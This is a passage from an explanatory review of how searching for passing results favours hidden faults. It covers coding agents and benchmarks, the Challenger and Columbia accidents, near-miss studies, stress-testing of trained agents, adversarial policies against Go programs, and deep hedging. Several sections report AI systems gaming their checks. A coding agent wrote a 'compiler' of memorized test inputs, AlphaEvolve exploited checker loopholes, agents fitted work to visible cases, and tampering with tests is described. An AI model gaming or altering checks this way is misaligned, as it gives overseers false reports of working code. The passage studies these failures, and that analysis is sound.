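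Tests that reject correct code can also make hidden faults more common among the programs that pass. Suppose that of every 1,000 candidates, 3 are correct and 1 is faulty but passes. If all the correct programs pass too, a quarter of the passing programs are faulty. That share rises to half if the tests wrongly reject two of the three correct programs, and to 100% if they reject all three.

### Missed cases, fitted programs and tampering

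Code that passes a test suite can still be wrong because the programmer or model overlooked a case. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) inspected ten programs that passed the basic tests of two benchmarks but failed the extended ones. Three of these programs did the task on ordinary inputs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers, which the basic tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list, and the third was too slow on large inputs.

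A program can instead be fitted to the tests, so that its success depends on their particular inputs. *SpecBench* describes a 2,900-line "compiler" that a coding agent wrote as a table of memorized test inputs. Such a program may pass every visible test but has no general method for handling new inputs. It isn't always clear whether a program was fitted to the tests or misses a case. GenProg's deletions weren't memorized answers, but they passed only because the tests had gaps.

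Tampering is a separate problem, in which an agent changes the tests or the way results are reported so that its code appears to pass. Adding more tests won't solve this if the agent can change those too. Counting tampering together with missed cases would make ordinary coding mistakes look like attempts to defeat the tests.

### When the fault improves the score

Some searches reward higher scores, not just passing, so a faulty program can gain an advantage much like the premium in the financial examples. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly uses a language model to rewrite programs and builds on the highest-scoring versions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several, but it also sometimes exploited loopholes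 in the checker, which they call a "cheating phenomenon".

One source of loopholes was a condition that must hold everywhere but that the checker tested only at separate points. Suppose a search is looking for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the smallest possible area under its curve. The correct minimum is 0. If the checker tests the function only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, it will accept:

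−A × sin²(10πx)

This function is zero at every tested point and negative between them, so its area is −A/2. Making A larger improves the score without limit. A stronger search is more likely to find such a function, and when it does, the invalid answer scores better than every valid one. Testing at every multiple of 0.01 would catch this function but not −A × sin²(100πx). Testing at fresh random points would expose both almost immediately.

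A proof avoids this problem because it covers every input. When AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for many prime numbers, Georgiev and colleagues often asked another AI system to prove a formula for its size. In one case they also obtained a proof that a computer could check. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves it to mathematicians to generalize AlphaEvolve's results on finite test sets.

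Scoring each program on many inputs did not entirely prevent AlphaEvolve from fitting its programs to those inputs. In one experiment, it slightly improved on a published construction with tricks that happened to work for small primes. Giving the system more examples did not always help either. Georgiev and colleagues found that its programs generalized better when they showed it earlier solutions only for small versions of a problem.

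A hidden fault can make a GPU kernel, a small program that runs calculations on a graphics processor, faster. Suppose a search rewards fast kernels and checks their output on random numbers. The task is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each number and dividing by the total. Carefully written code first subtracts the largest number from every entry, which keeps the powers from becoming too large to store and doesn't change the answer.

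A kernel that skips this step does less work. It also passes the tests if their inputs come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, because those inputs almost never exceed 10. The search would therefore select it over a correct kernel. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, e⁸⁹ is too large to store, so a single input of 89 ruins the output. A million more random tests would almost certainly miss this fault if they drew inputs from the same distribution.

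*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports a real example of a speed premium. An agent working on MicroPython, a compact version of Python, built shortcuts that sped up individual practice programs instead of improving the core interpreter. It then measured speed only on those programs.

### Does more optimization produce more false passes?

If searching for programs that pass a fixed set of tests favors those with hidden faults, searching harder should raise the share of passing programs that fail held-out tests. The simplest way to search harder is to make more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues had several language models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem. They accepted the first program that passed the basic tests, then checked it on the extended ones. They accepted wrong programs more often as they allowed more attempts.

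Programs that pass on later attempts are more likely to be faulty because models solve easy problems within a few attempts. The later passes come mostly from hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The faulty share on any one problem shouldn't change, since the attempts are independent.

Suppose half of 100 problems are easy and half are hard. On an easy problem, each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of being faulty but passing the tests. On a hard problem, those chances are 0.5% and 1%.

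| Attempts allowed per problem | Problems with a passing program | Passing programs that are faulty | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 57 | 6 | 10% |
| 100 | 89 | 27 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 34 | 34% |

The faulty share rises roughly ninefold, although the tests are no more misleading on the thousandth attempt than on the first. The rise comes from missed exposure on a growing number of hard problems. If a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, ten attempts per problem are better than one in this example, but a hundred are worse than none. At the same ratio of harm to benefit, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted.

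They also found that weaker models had more false passes, so a weak model with unlimited attempts could still be less accurate than a strong model on its first try. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between accuracy and false passes on three coding benchmarks.

Refinement could do more harm than repeated attempts, because the model revises its code in response to a test. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied this on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Bug reports seldom come with tests, so an AI tool wrote one for each. If a patch failed its test, a language model revised the patch or the test up to 15 times. The researchers then ran the developers' tests, which the model had not seen.

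| Model | False passes before refinement | False passes after refinement | False passes among patches rescued by refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) | 14 of 22 |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) | 13 of 22 |

Most of the rescued patches were wrong. The models may have fitted them to the visible test, or the bugs may have been hard, since the models had failed to fix them the first time. To reduce fitting, Ahmed and colleagues hid the test and told the models only whether the patch had passed. False passes remained common, ranging from 8 of 14 to 13 of 18 depending on the model and the other information it received. This suggests that hard bugs or poor tests were the main cause, although the samples are small.

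Poor tests are a plausible cause because a model can repeat a mistake from its code in the tests it writes. *Verification Trap* (2026) gave models coding problems that falsely stated the input list was already sorted. The models then wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, which would have exposed code that relied on that statement. When Ahmed and colleagues used the developers' tests for refinement instead, only 5.8% of passing patches from Claude and 11.3% from GPT-4o failed the projects' older tests.

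SpecBench varies the length of the search on 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. More search steps did not reliably close the gap between the two pass rates, and in several settings the gap grew. The search method that produced the largest gap depended on the agent. For Codex, it was always keeping the version with the best visible score, and for OpenCode, it was exploring several branches.

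The growing gap is weaker evidence of drift than it appears. An early program might pass 20% of the visible tests and 15% of the held-out ones, while a later version passes 100% and 60%. The later version is much better, even though the gap has grown from 5 points to 40. SpecBench treats the whole gap as a sign that an agent has gamed the tests, but some of it could arise because features can be harder to get right in combination.

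OWE-Bench controlled for this problem on a task about designing concrete buildings by comparing the agents' gap with the gap for the best known designs on the same two sets of cases. The agents' gap was larger by 0.107 points of reward (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. The other half is a more reasonable estimate of overfitting than the raw gap.

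*AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build and improve other agents, gives clearer evidence of drift. When the coding agents optimized an existing agent, its score rose by 13.1 points on visible cases but only 1.8 on held-out ones. Both sets came from the same pool, so the gap probably isn't due to harder held-out cases. In 14 of 25 runs, the coding agents fitted their work to the visible cases.

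On one benchmark in that study, two DeepSeek models made their agents recognize keywords from the visible task categories and follow instructions prepared for them. Scores on the visible tasks, which guided the optimization, rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points, while held-out scores fell by 15.2 and 15.1. Overall, though, held-out scores still rose slightly.

There is less evidence on whether more training steps make passing programs more likely to contain hidden faults. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the final version of a model reached a higher training reward, 0.752, while its reward on held-out problems fell to 0.539. This drop shows overfitting to the training problems, but it doesn't measure hidden faults because the held-out problems were new, not extra tests of programs that had already passed. To measure hidden faults,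 researchers would need to save versions of a model throughout training and run the passing programs from each version on a much larger set of tests.

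## Do organizations drift toward the edge of safe operation?

Organizations that run hazardous equipment also make repeated small changes and keep the ones that seem to work. A ferry company might shorten its time in port, and if the next hundred sailings go well, the shorter stop becomes normal. The company saves money every month, but the accident that the shorter stop makes more likely may be years away. Several accident researchers think this process can lead an organization to disaster without anyone choosing to take a large risk.

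### Three accounts of drift

In *Challenger* (1988), Starbuck and Milliken study the loss of the space shuttle in 1986. They argue that repeated success changes people's beliefs about the odds of further success. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, then keep adjusting the system based on what they think they have learned. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning and say it lowers the chance of success and continues until something serious fails.

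Suppose a ferry has four independent defences against sinking. Each fails on one voyage in ten, and the ferry sinks only if all of them fail on the same voyage. To save money, the company removes one defence after every 100 voyages without an accident.

| Defences left | Chance of sinking per voyage | Chance of 100 safe voyages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 37% |
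| 1 | 1 in 10 | under 0.01% |

The company has about a 90% chance of getting down to two defences without an accident, when each voyage is a hundred times as dangerous as at the start. The ferry then sinks with two defences left in 57% of cases and with one left in 33%. The saving has the same role as the premium, since without it the company would have no reason to remove defences.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same accident in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and rejected the common view that managers had knowingly broken rules or gambled with lives. She described a "normalization of deviance", in which a group sees a result that the design did not allow for, investigates it, and finds a reason to accept it. The group then expects such results, and compares the next, slightly worse one with this new expectation instead of the original design. On this account, past flights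 change what counts as a clean record as well as the estimate of risk.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, put less weight on what people conclude from experience. His model sets three boundaries on work: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safety. People vary how they work from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers push for efficiency, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Together, these pressures move the work away from the first two boundaries and toward the limit of safety, which is much harder to see.

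Backup systems make that limit even harder to see. When one of several defences stops working, nothing visible happens, so it can stay broken. How much risk one person can safely take also depends on which defences other people have already weakened.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Its owners had moved it to a port whose berth didn't suit it, passenger numbers and truck loads exceeded the limits, and the crew worked under time pressure. Different departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to keep its own costs down, and none could easily see the decisions' combined effect.

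In principle, records from before an accident could distinguish the three accounts. Starbuck and Milliken's account predicts that people's estimates of the risk fall, and Vaughan's predicts that official limits widen. In Rasmussen's model, drift can occur even if neither happens, as long as the pressure to reduce cost and effort continues.

### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, sealed each joint, with the second ring as a backup. The design did not account for hot gas damaging either ring.

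| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded 0.053 inches of a primary ring on the second flight | Flights continued |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once pressure had bent the joint | NASA listed the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Two more primary rings had eroded | The risk was acceptable, because calculations put the most possible erosion at 0.090 inches and a test ring had held with 0.095 inches missing |
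| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, soot had passed the primary ring in two joints | Cold made this more likely and the next flight could do the same, but the risk was acceptable |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and the backup had eroded too | NASA formally barred further launches until someone resolved the problem, then waived the bar for every later flight |

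This history fits Vaughan's account closely. Officials discussed the damage in formal reviews and wrote down their reasons for accepting it. Launches continued even after the April 1985 erosion reached nearly twice the calculated maximum, although that erosion occurred in a different kind of joint.

Officials also said the rings had a safety factor of three, because the erosion seen in January 1985 was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in tests. A member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident objected that this misused the term. A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times its expected load without any damage, whereas the rings were already eroding in normal use, for reasons nobody fully understood.

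Starbuck and Milliken's account also fits, because officials treated earlier successful flights as evidence of safety. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights before Challenger's last could not support the managers' figure, since the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after that many successes is still about 12%. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79%. The program eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

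NASA could have estimated the risk from the reliability of each part, but it generally preferred to rely on careful design. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* traces this preference partly to a contractor's calculation during the Apollo program, which gave NASA less than a 5% chance of landing someone on the moon and bringing them home. NASA's head ended the work. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded, so the estimate was probably far too low. Estimates of the probability of events that haven't happened can be much too high or much too low.

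### The data left out the night before launch

The weather forecast for January 28, 1986 was far colder than on any earlier launch day. On a conference call the night before, Thiokol's engineers urged NASA to wait until the joints had warmed to at least 53°F. Vice recounts that Larry Mulloy, a NASA manager, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?" Thiokol's managers then conferred in private and withdrew the objection.

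The engineers found it hard to show that cold caused the damage. The coldest flight had the worst soot, but a flight at 75°F also had soot. Booster-section joints had been damaged on seven flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious trend. The discussion left out the flights with no damage, apparently because people thought they gave no information about the effect of temperature. Cherry's statistics teaching sheet, *Challenger*, uses the case to show the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data.

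With the missing flights included, ring damage was more common in cold weather. Engineers had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 flights. All four flights below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250. In the 1989 article that Cherry's sheet draws on, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% if the launch had waited for 60°F.

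Uneventful flights are misleading when people only count them as successes. Here they would have helped, because the engineers knew the temperature of each flight and could have compared the uneventful flights with those that had damage.

The launch was also 22 degrees colder than any before it. A booster joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. By the three-cause test, NASA's record had the wrong conditions as well as too few episodes. Another hundred launches in warm weather would have revealed little about a launch this cold.

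### What Columbia adds

The shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, again killing seven people. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the shuttle's wing during launch and damaged the heat shield. Foam had come loose on most earlier flights, and by then NASA treated it mainly as a repair problem.

This time, NASA knew about the strike while Columbia was still in orbit. Engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them, partly because they did not believe that foam could do serious harm. Past flights had left such a good impression that looking for damage seemed unnecessary, which is the hot stove effect in reverse. Images might not have saved the crew, but they could have shown before re-entry that the managers were wrong about foam.

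### Experiments with near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

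This is a form of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. The original 1988 study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people and again found higher ratings for medical decisions that turned out well.

In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley had participants operate a simulated Mars rover, choosing what it would do each day. In one experiment, all participants saw the same data on failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information made riskier choices. They felt safer, but they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

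It can be reasonable to feel somewhat safer after a success, so the experiments need a standard of comparison. Suppose a rover's wheels are either weak or strong, and its operator thinks the two are equally likely.

| Result of one drive | Weak wheels | Strong wheels | Estimated chance that the next drive breaks a wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheel cracks but holds | 50% | 5% | 9.2% |
| No damage | 40% | 94% | 3.7% |
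| A wheel breaks | 10% | 1% | n/a |

Before the drive, the estimated chance of a break is 5.5%. An operator who sees a crack should raise the estimate to 9.2%, because cracks are ten times as common with weak wheels. The 9.2% excludes the extra danger of driving on a cracked wheel. But an operator who records only that the rover survived will lower the estimate to 5.3%. Counting the near miss as a success therefore moves the estimate in the wrong direction. NASA's eroded O-rings were similar evidence, since each showed how close gas had come to getting through.

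People can also draw the opposite lesson from a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and about oil rigs in a storm's path. People became more willing to take risks when they saw a past near miss as a disaster that had not happened, but took more precautions when they saw it as one that had almost happened. Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, draws on this distinction to advise safety staff on how to describe near misses to colleagues.

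But an organization can learn from a near miss only if someone recognizes and reports it. Only 33% of the 349 nurses surveyed in *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* correctly identified a near miss, and about half rarely or never reported them. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, reports that people at NASA recognized near misses more often when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency.

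The best evidence from whole organizations comes from American airlines. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, found in data from 1990 to 2007 that airlines became safer after accidents, including those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning. This suggests that organizations can learn without suffering a disaster but may overlook the near misses that look most like ordinary successes.

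### Organizations that work safely near the edge

Long clean records don't seem to make every organization drift toward danger. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied several organizations that had such records and seemed especially safe, including US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick helped develop their findings into a theory of high-reliability organizations. People in these organizations treat small faults as possible signs of larger ones and rehearse for events that have never happened. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop flight operations.

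The report of a 1989 World Bank workshop describes such organizations as working efficiently and safely near the boundary of safety. Rasmussen's advice is compatible with that. He doubts that wide safety margins last, because people under pressure use them up, and he recommends showing workers the boundary and letting them practice near it. Working close to a known limit may then be safer than relying on a large margin that shrinks unnoticed.

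The ferry example shows why attention to small faults can help so much. With all four defences in place, the ferry would sink once in 10,000 voyages, so we would learn almost nothing about that risk from counting sinkings over 100 voyages. But at least one defence fails on about 34 of those voyages. An inspector who records these failures can estimate that each defence fails about a tenth of the time and multiply the four rates to get 1 in 10,000.

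That calculation fails if the defences share a weakness. Suppose a rushed schedule disables all four on 1% of voyages. The ferry would then sink about once in 100 voyages, although each defence would still fail only about 11% of the time. Rasmussen thinks such shared pressures are common, which is one reason to check whether defences fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

The evidence for high reliability is also weaker because the researchers chose these organizations partly for their good safety records, and some may have been lucky. An aircraft carrier's record of thousands of launches is long enough to rule out a high rate of flying accidents, but twenty years without a meltdown is too short to rule out a dangerous rate of meltdowns at a nuclear plant.

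### The problem of hindsight

The evidence for drift is also selected, because investigators usually look for drift only after an accident. Rasmussen bases his claim partly on court reports from disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. But he also says that people almost never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear plants, and that civil servants can go on strike by obeying every rule. He warns that after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice.

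Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies cut corners, and ten accidents strike companies at random. About nine of the ten investigations will find cut corners, even though cutting them made no difference. To find out whether cutting corners causes accidents, investigators would also have to look at companies that had no accident. The O-ring records avoid part of this problem, because NASA wrote down its concerns and waivers before Challenger's last flight. But they come from one program that researchers chose to study because it had failed.

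A 2014 plane crash led to a rare comparison of this kind. A business jet failed to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, because its crew had left the flight controls locked, which a standard check would have revealed. US investigators found that the crew had skipped the full check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. The National Business Aviation Association then examined about 144,000 business flights and found that crews had done only a partial check on 16% and no proper check on 2%.

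The Bedford crew therefore skipped the check far more often than other crews, which hindsight alone doesn't explain. But other crews had also taken off without a full check about 25,000 times, and the figures don't show whether anyone's habits had worsened over time, as a claim of drift requires. A better test would follow many organizations for years, measure their working practices before anyone knew which would have accidents, and see whether those practices worsened fastest where the savings were largest.

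### How far an organization resembles an optimizer

Rasmussen's model resembles gradient training. People learn from small variations in daily work which changes save money or effort, and they shift their work in that direction. The loss that would push them back is rare, so it usually doesn't occur to correct the shift. Safety campaigns push the other way, but he says they work only while the pressure continues, much as a neural network can stop avoiding a danger once its training no longer includes it.

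An organization can also adapt to a safety improvement in a way that cancels its benefit. Rasmussen gives the example of antilock brakes, which may lead people to drive closer to the limit of control. If the new limit is also more abrupt, drivers have less chance to recover, and the brakes can make driving more dangerous.

The comparison is weakest where people understand how a system works. Thiokol's engineers had never seen a launch at 31°F, but they could object before any disaster because they knew that cold rubber stiffens and seals more slowly. An optimizer that has only its scores can't draw on that kind of knowledge, and it can't respond to an eroded O-ring unless the score includes erosion.

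What people know affects the outcome only if their organization acts on it. The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers felt that NASA wanted them to prove the flight was unsafe, although reviews normally asked them to prove that a flight was safe. They could not use past flights to prove the danger, because none had launched in such cold weather.

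## Evidence from trained control, game-playing and hedging agents

Researchers can run a policy thousands of times in a simulator to find out how dangerous it is, which is impossible with a shuttle launch. This lets them test for drift, but few studies of trained agents have done so in full.

### A humanoid that almost never fell

Uesato and colleagues studied two kinds of simulated agent. One controlled a humanoid body and earned more reward the higher it held its head. The other drove a race car and earned more for moving faster along the track. The episode ended with a large penalty if the humanoid's head dropped below 0.7 meters or the car hit a wall, so the score included the failures that mattered.

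Each humanoid trained for roughly 275,000 episodes. The median of the five finished humanoids fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a test as long as the whole training run would still have an 8% chance of recording no falls, and a test of 1,000 episodes would have a 99% chance. The median car failed much more often, hitting a wall about once in 1,000 episodes.

The humanoid's tests started from the same range of standing poses as its training, so the test conditions were also appropriate. By the three-cause test, the problem was too few episodes.

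### Using weaker agents to find failures

To find failures faster, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict how likely the agent was to fail, given only the starting conditions. The finished humanoid fell too rarely to supply examples, so the predictor learned from versions saved earlier in training and versions with random noise added to their actions, all of which failed more often. This works only if weak and strong versions tend to fail from similar starting points.

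The search then repeats these steps until the agent fails:

1. It draws 10,000 random starting poses for the humanoid, or 1,000 random tracks for the car.
2. It picks the one that the predictor rates as most dangerous.
3. It runs the agent from there.

The expected number of episodes before a failure dropped from about 110,000 to 33 for the median humanoid and from about 1,000 to 5 for the median car. The median improvement was 3,100-fold for humanoids and 198-fold for cars. The reduction in time was smaller because the predictor also needs training. Finding a humanoid's fall took about 76 minutes in total, compared with 77 hours of random testing.

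A failure found this way proves that the agent can fail but not how often it does. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which runs dangerous starts more often than they normally occur and gives their results less weight to compensate. Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and the agent fails on 1 in 1,000 of those and never on the others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester who runs 10,000 random starts will probably see no failures, but one who runs 10,000 hard starts will see about ten. Multiplying the failure rate on hard starts by 1% then gives an estimate of the overall rate.

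Nobody knows exactly which starts are hard, so the researchers chose each start with a probability proportional to its normal frequency times the square root of its predicted failure rate. This gives the least variable estimate if the predictions are correct, and the estimate is still right on average if they are wrong, as long as every start that can lead to failure has some chance of being run.

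| Episodes needed to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence | Random testing | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Car | 11,000 | 750 |

These savings are far smaller than those from the search because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while the search only has to find a single failure.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This usually helped find failures in the humanoids, but for one humanoid it found none. That humanoid had learned to handle the poses that once made it fall, but it still fell from others.

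### Choosing among 50 versions

In one part of the study, Uesato and colleagues ranked 50 versions of the humanoid taken from different points in training. As they ran more scoring episodes, they repeatedly selected the version with the lowest estimated fall rate and looked up its true rate in the separate test of 160,000 episodes per version.

After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 versions of the agent were still tied because none of them had fallen. The 50 versions seem to have shared those episodes, at about 10,000 each, since all but two fell in a longer test. Testing with importance sampling soon eliminated the worst versions, and the version selected this way fell less than a third as often as the one selected by random testing.

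This is missed exposure rather than drift, because the test counted only falls and a dangerous version could at best tie with a safe one. Drift could have appeared only if the researchers had selected on reward. A humanoid that stretches to its full height may earn extra reward for head height but balance worse, much as the Ant robot described earlier earned more by running too fast. The study doesn't compare reward with fall rate across the 50 versions, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

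Uesato and colleagues report that the fall rate went up and down during training, and that the final version was not a safe choice. If training had been drifting toward risk, the rate would probably have climbed more consistently. They think falls had become too rare to guide the training, which fits the pattern, though forgetting could also produce it.

### Mazes that defeat capable agents

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues started with a three-dimensional maze task on which trained agents had reached human-level average scores. They optimized the structure of the mazes to make the agents fail. Some of the resulting mazes were surprisingly simple, yet the agents never found the goal. The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with very different network designs.

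The ordinary tests were too short if the training maze generator could produce the difficult mazes, and used the wrong conditions if it could not. Either way, the average score did not reveal the agents' risk of failing on these mazes. Different agents failed on the same mazes, which suggests a shared cause, such as a bias in the training mazes, and makes bad luck in a single training run less likely. The result gives no evidence that failing on these mazes helped the agents on ordinary ones, as drift would require.

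A policy can also do well in training by pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) discusses mazes in which the goal is usually in one corner. If the goal is elsewhere in 1 of 10,000 mazes, then in 99% of 100-maze tests, a policy that always heads for the corner will score the same as one that looks for the goal. Heading for the corner has no scoring advantage, but it may be easier to learn, just as faulty programs that pass a test suite are easier to find than correct ones.

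### Go programs that lose to weak players

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, learned mostly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents only to beat KataGo. Each opponent played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

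The most successful opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it loses to human amateurs. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched much further ahead, using ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

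KataGo's training score penalized this mistake, because losing the ring means losing the game. The weakness more likely arose because such rings hardly ever appeared in self-play. After the discovery, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games started from positions where the trap was already under way. About five months later, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only a little search.

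KataGo's losses to the ring trap are mainly a failure outside its training conditions rather than a rare loss within them. A ring could in principle arise in self-play, and enough games might eventually have taught KataGo to handle it. But nothing in self-play particularly favors setting the trap, while a hostile opponent can set it in every game. The frequency of rings in self-play is therefore almost no guide to the risk in use.

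The later defences show that a clean record against one opponent may not hold once that opponent is trained further. One improved version of KataGo won all 50 games against its opponent, which by the rule of three put the upper limit on its loss rate against that opponent at about 6%. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the improved versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo now searched much further ahead.

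Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences and trained new opponents against each.

| Defence | Result against new opponents |
|---|---|
| Starting some self-play games from known traps | Lost 56% of games, even with 65,536 search steps per move |
| Nine rounds of training against a series of new opponents | Lost 81% of games with 512 search steps per move |
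| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | Still lost to ring attacks |

After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the opponents it had trained on. The opponent that beat it 81% of the time was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It used another version of the ring attack. To a human, the versions look much alike and are about equally easy to stop. Like the humanoid that coped with its old starting poses, KataGo had learned to handle specific failures but still had the general weakness.

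Tseng and colleagues ruled out one type of network as the cause and suspect self-play instead. A program that only plays equally strong copies of itself may have little incentive to explore, and may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that fails for rings. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly that other explanations failed.

Neither Go study tests whether KataGo's weakness helps it win ordinary games, as drift would require. The closest evidence of such a benefit comes from an earlier attack, which tricked KataGo into ending the game while behind by passing too soon. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule against passing while the result could still change. With the rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against that attacker, but only 917 of 2,000 (46%) against the version without the rule. Wang and colleagues describe the two versions as about equally strong, but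 if there were few draws, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

The unprotected version therefore seems to have been slightly stronger in ordinary games, but with a hidden weakness. However, the researchers added the rule after training, so the difference may come from the rule being crude. The difference doesn't show that training favored early passing because early passing won more games.

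### Hedges that learned to speculate

A closer candidate for drift comes from finance. A bank that sells a call option has to pay the buyer if a share price ends above an agreed level. To limit its risk, the bank usually holds some of the shares. In the standard method, delta hedging, it holds 0.6 shares if a $1 rise in the share price would raise the option's value by $0.60, and it adjusts the holding as prices change. Deep hedging replaces this rule with a neural network trained on simulated price paths.

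In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) warned that the network learns to speculate as well as hedge. The S&P 500 had risen over the previous ten years, so a simulator based on that history would make selling puts and holding shares look like a winning strategy. Lo's hypothetical fund also sold puts, but here a network could learn to do so in training.

The speculation comes from the training objective. One that Buehler and colleagues use, for a final gain or loss X and an aversion to risk λ, is to maximize:

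−(1/λ) × ln(average of e^(−λX))

Like the formula that Sabbaghi and colleagues used against forgetting, this gives extra weight to bad outcomes, but it still rewards profit. The best policy for a bank with no options to hedge is therefore to bet on whatever trend the simulator contains. When trading is free, Buehler and colleagues show that the network's ideal position is a simple sum:

trained position = true hedge + best bet with nothing to hedge

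The bet is the same whatever option the bank has sold. If returns are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its size is μ/(λσ²), so it grows in proportion to the estimated trend. If yearly returns have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, the mean estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of about 5 points. A market with no trend would then appear to gain at least 5% a year in about one decade in six, and the network would bet on that apparent trend.

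To remove the bet, Buehler and colleagues change how much each simulated path counts:

1. They train a network to trade with nothing to hedge, which finds the best bet.
2. They weight each path by e^(−λ × the bet's gain on that path), so paths on which the bet made money count for less.
3. They train the hedge on the reweighted paths.

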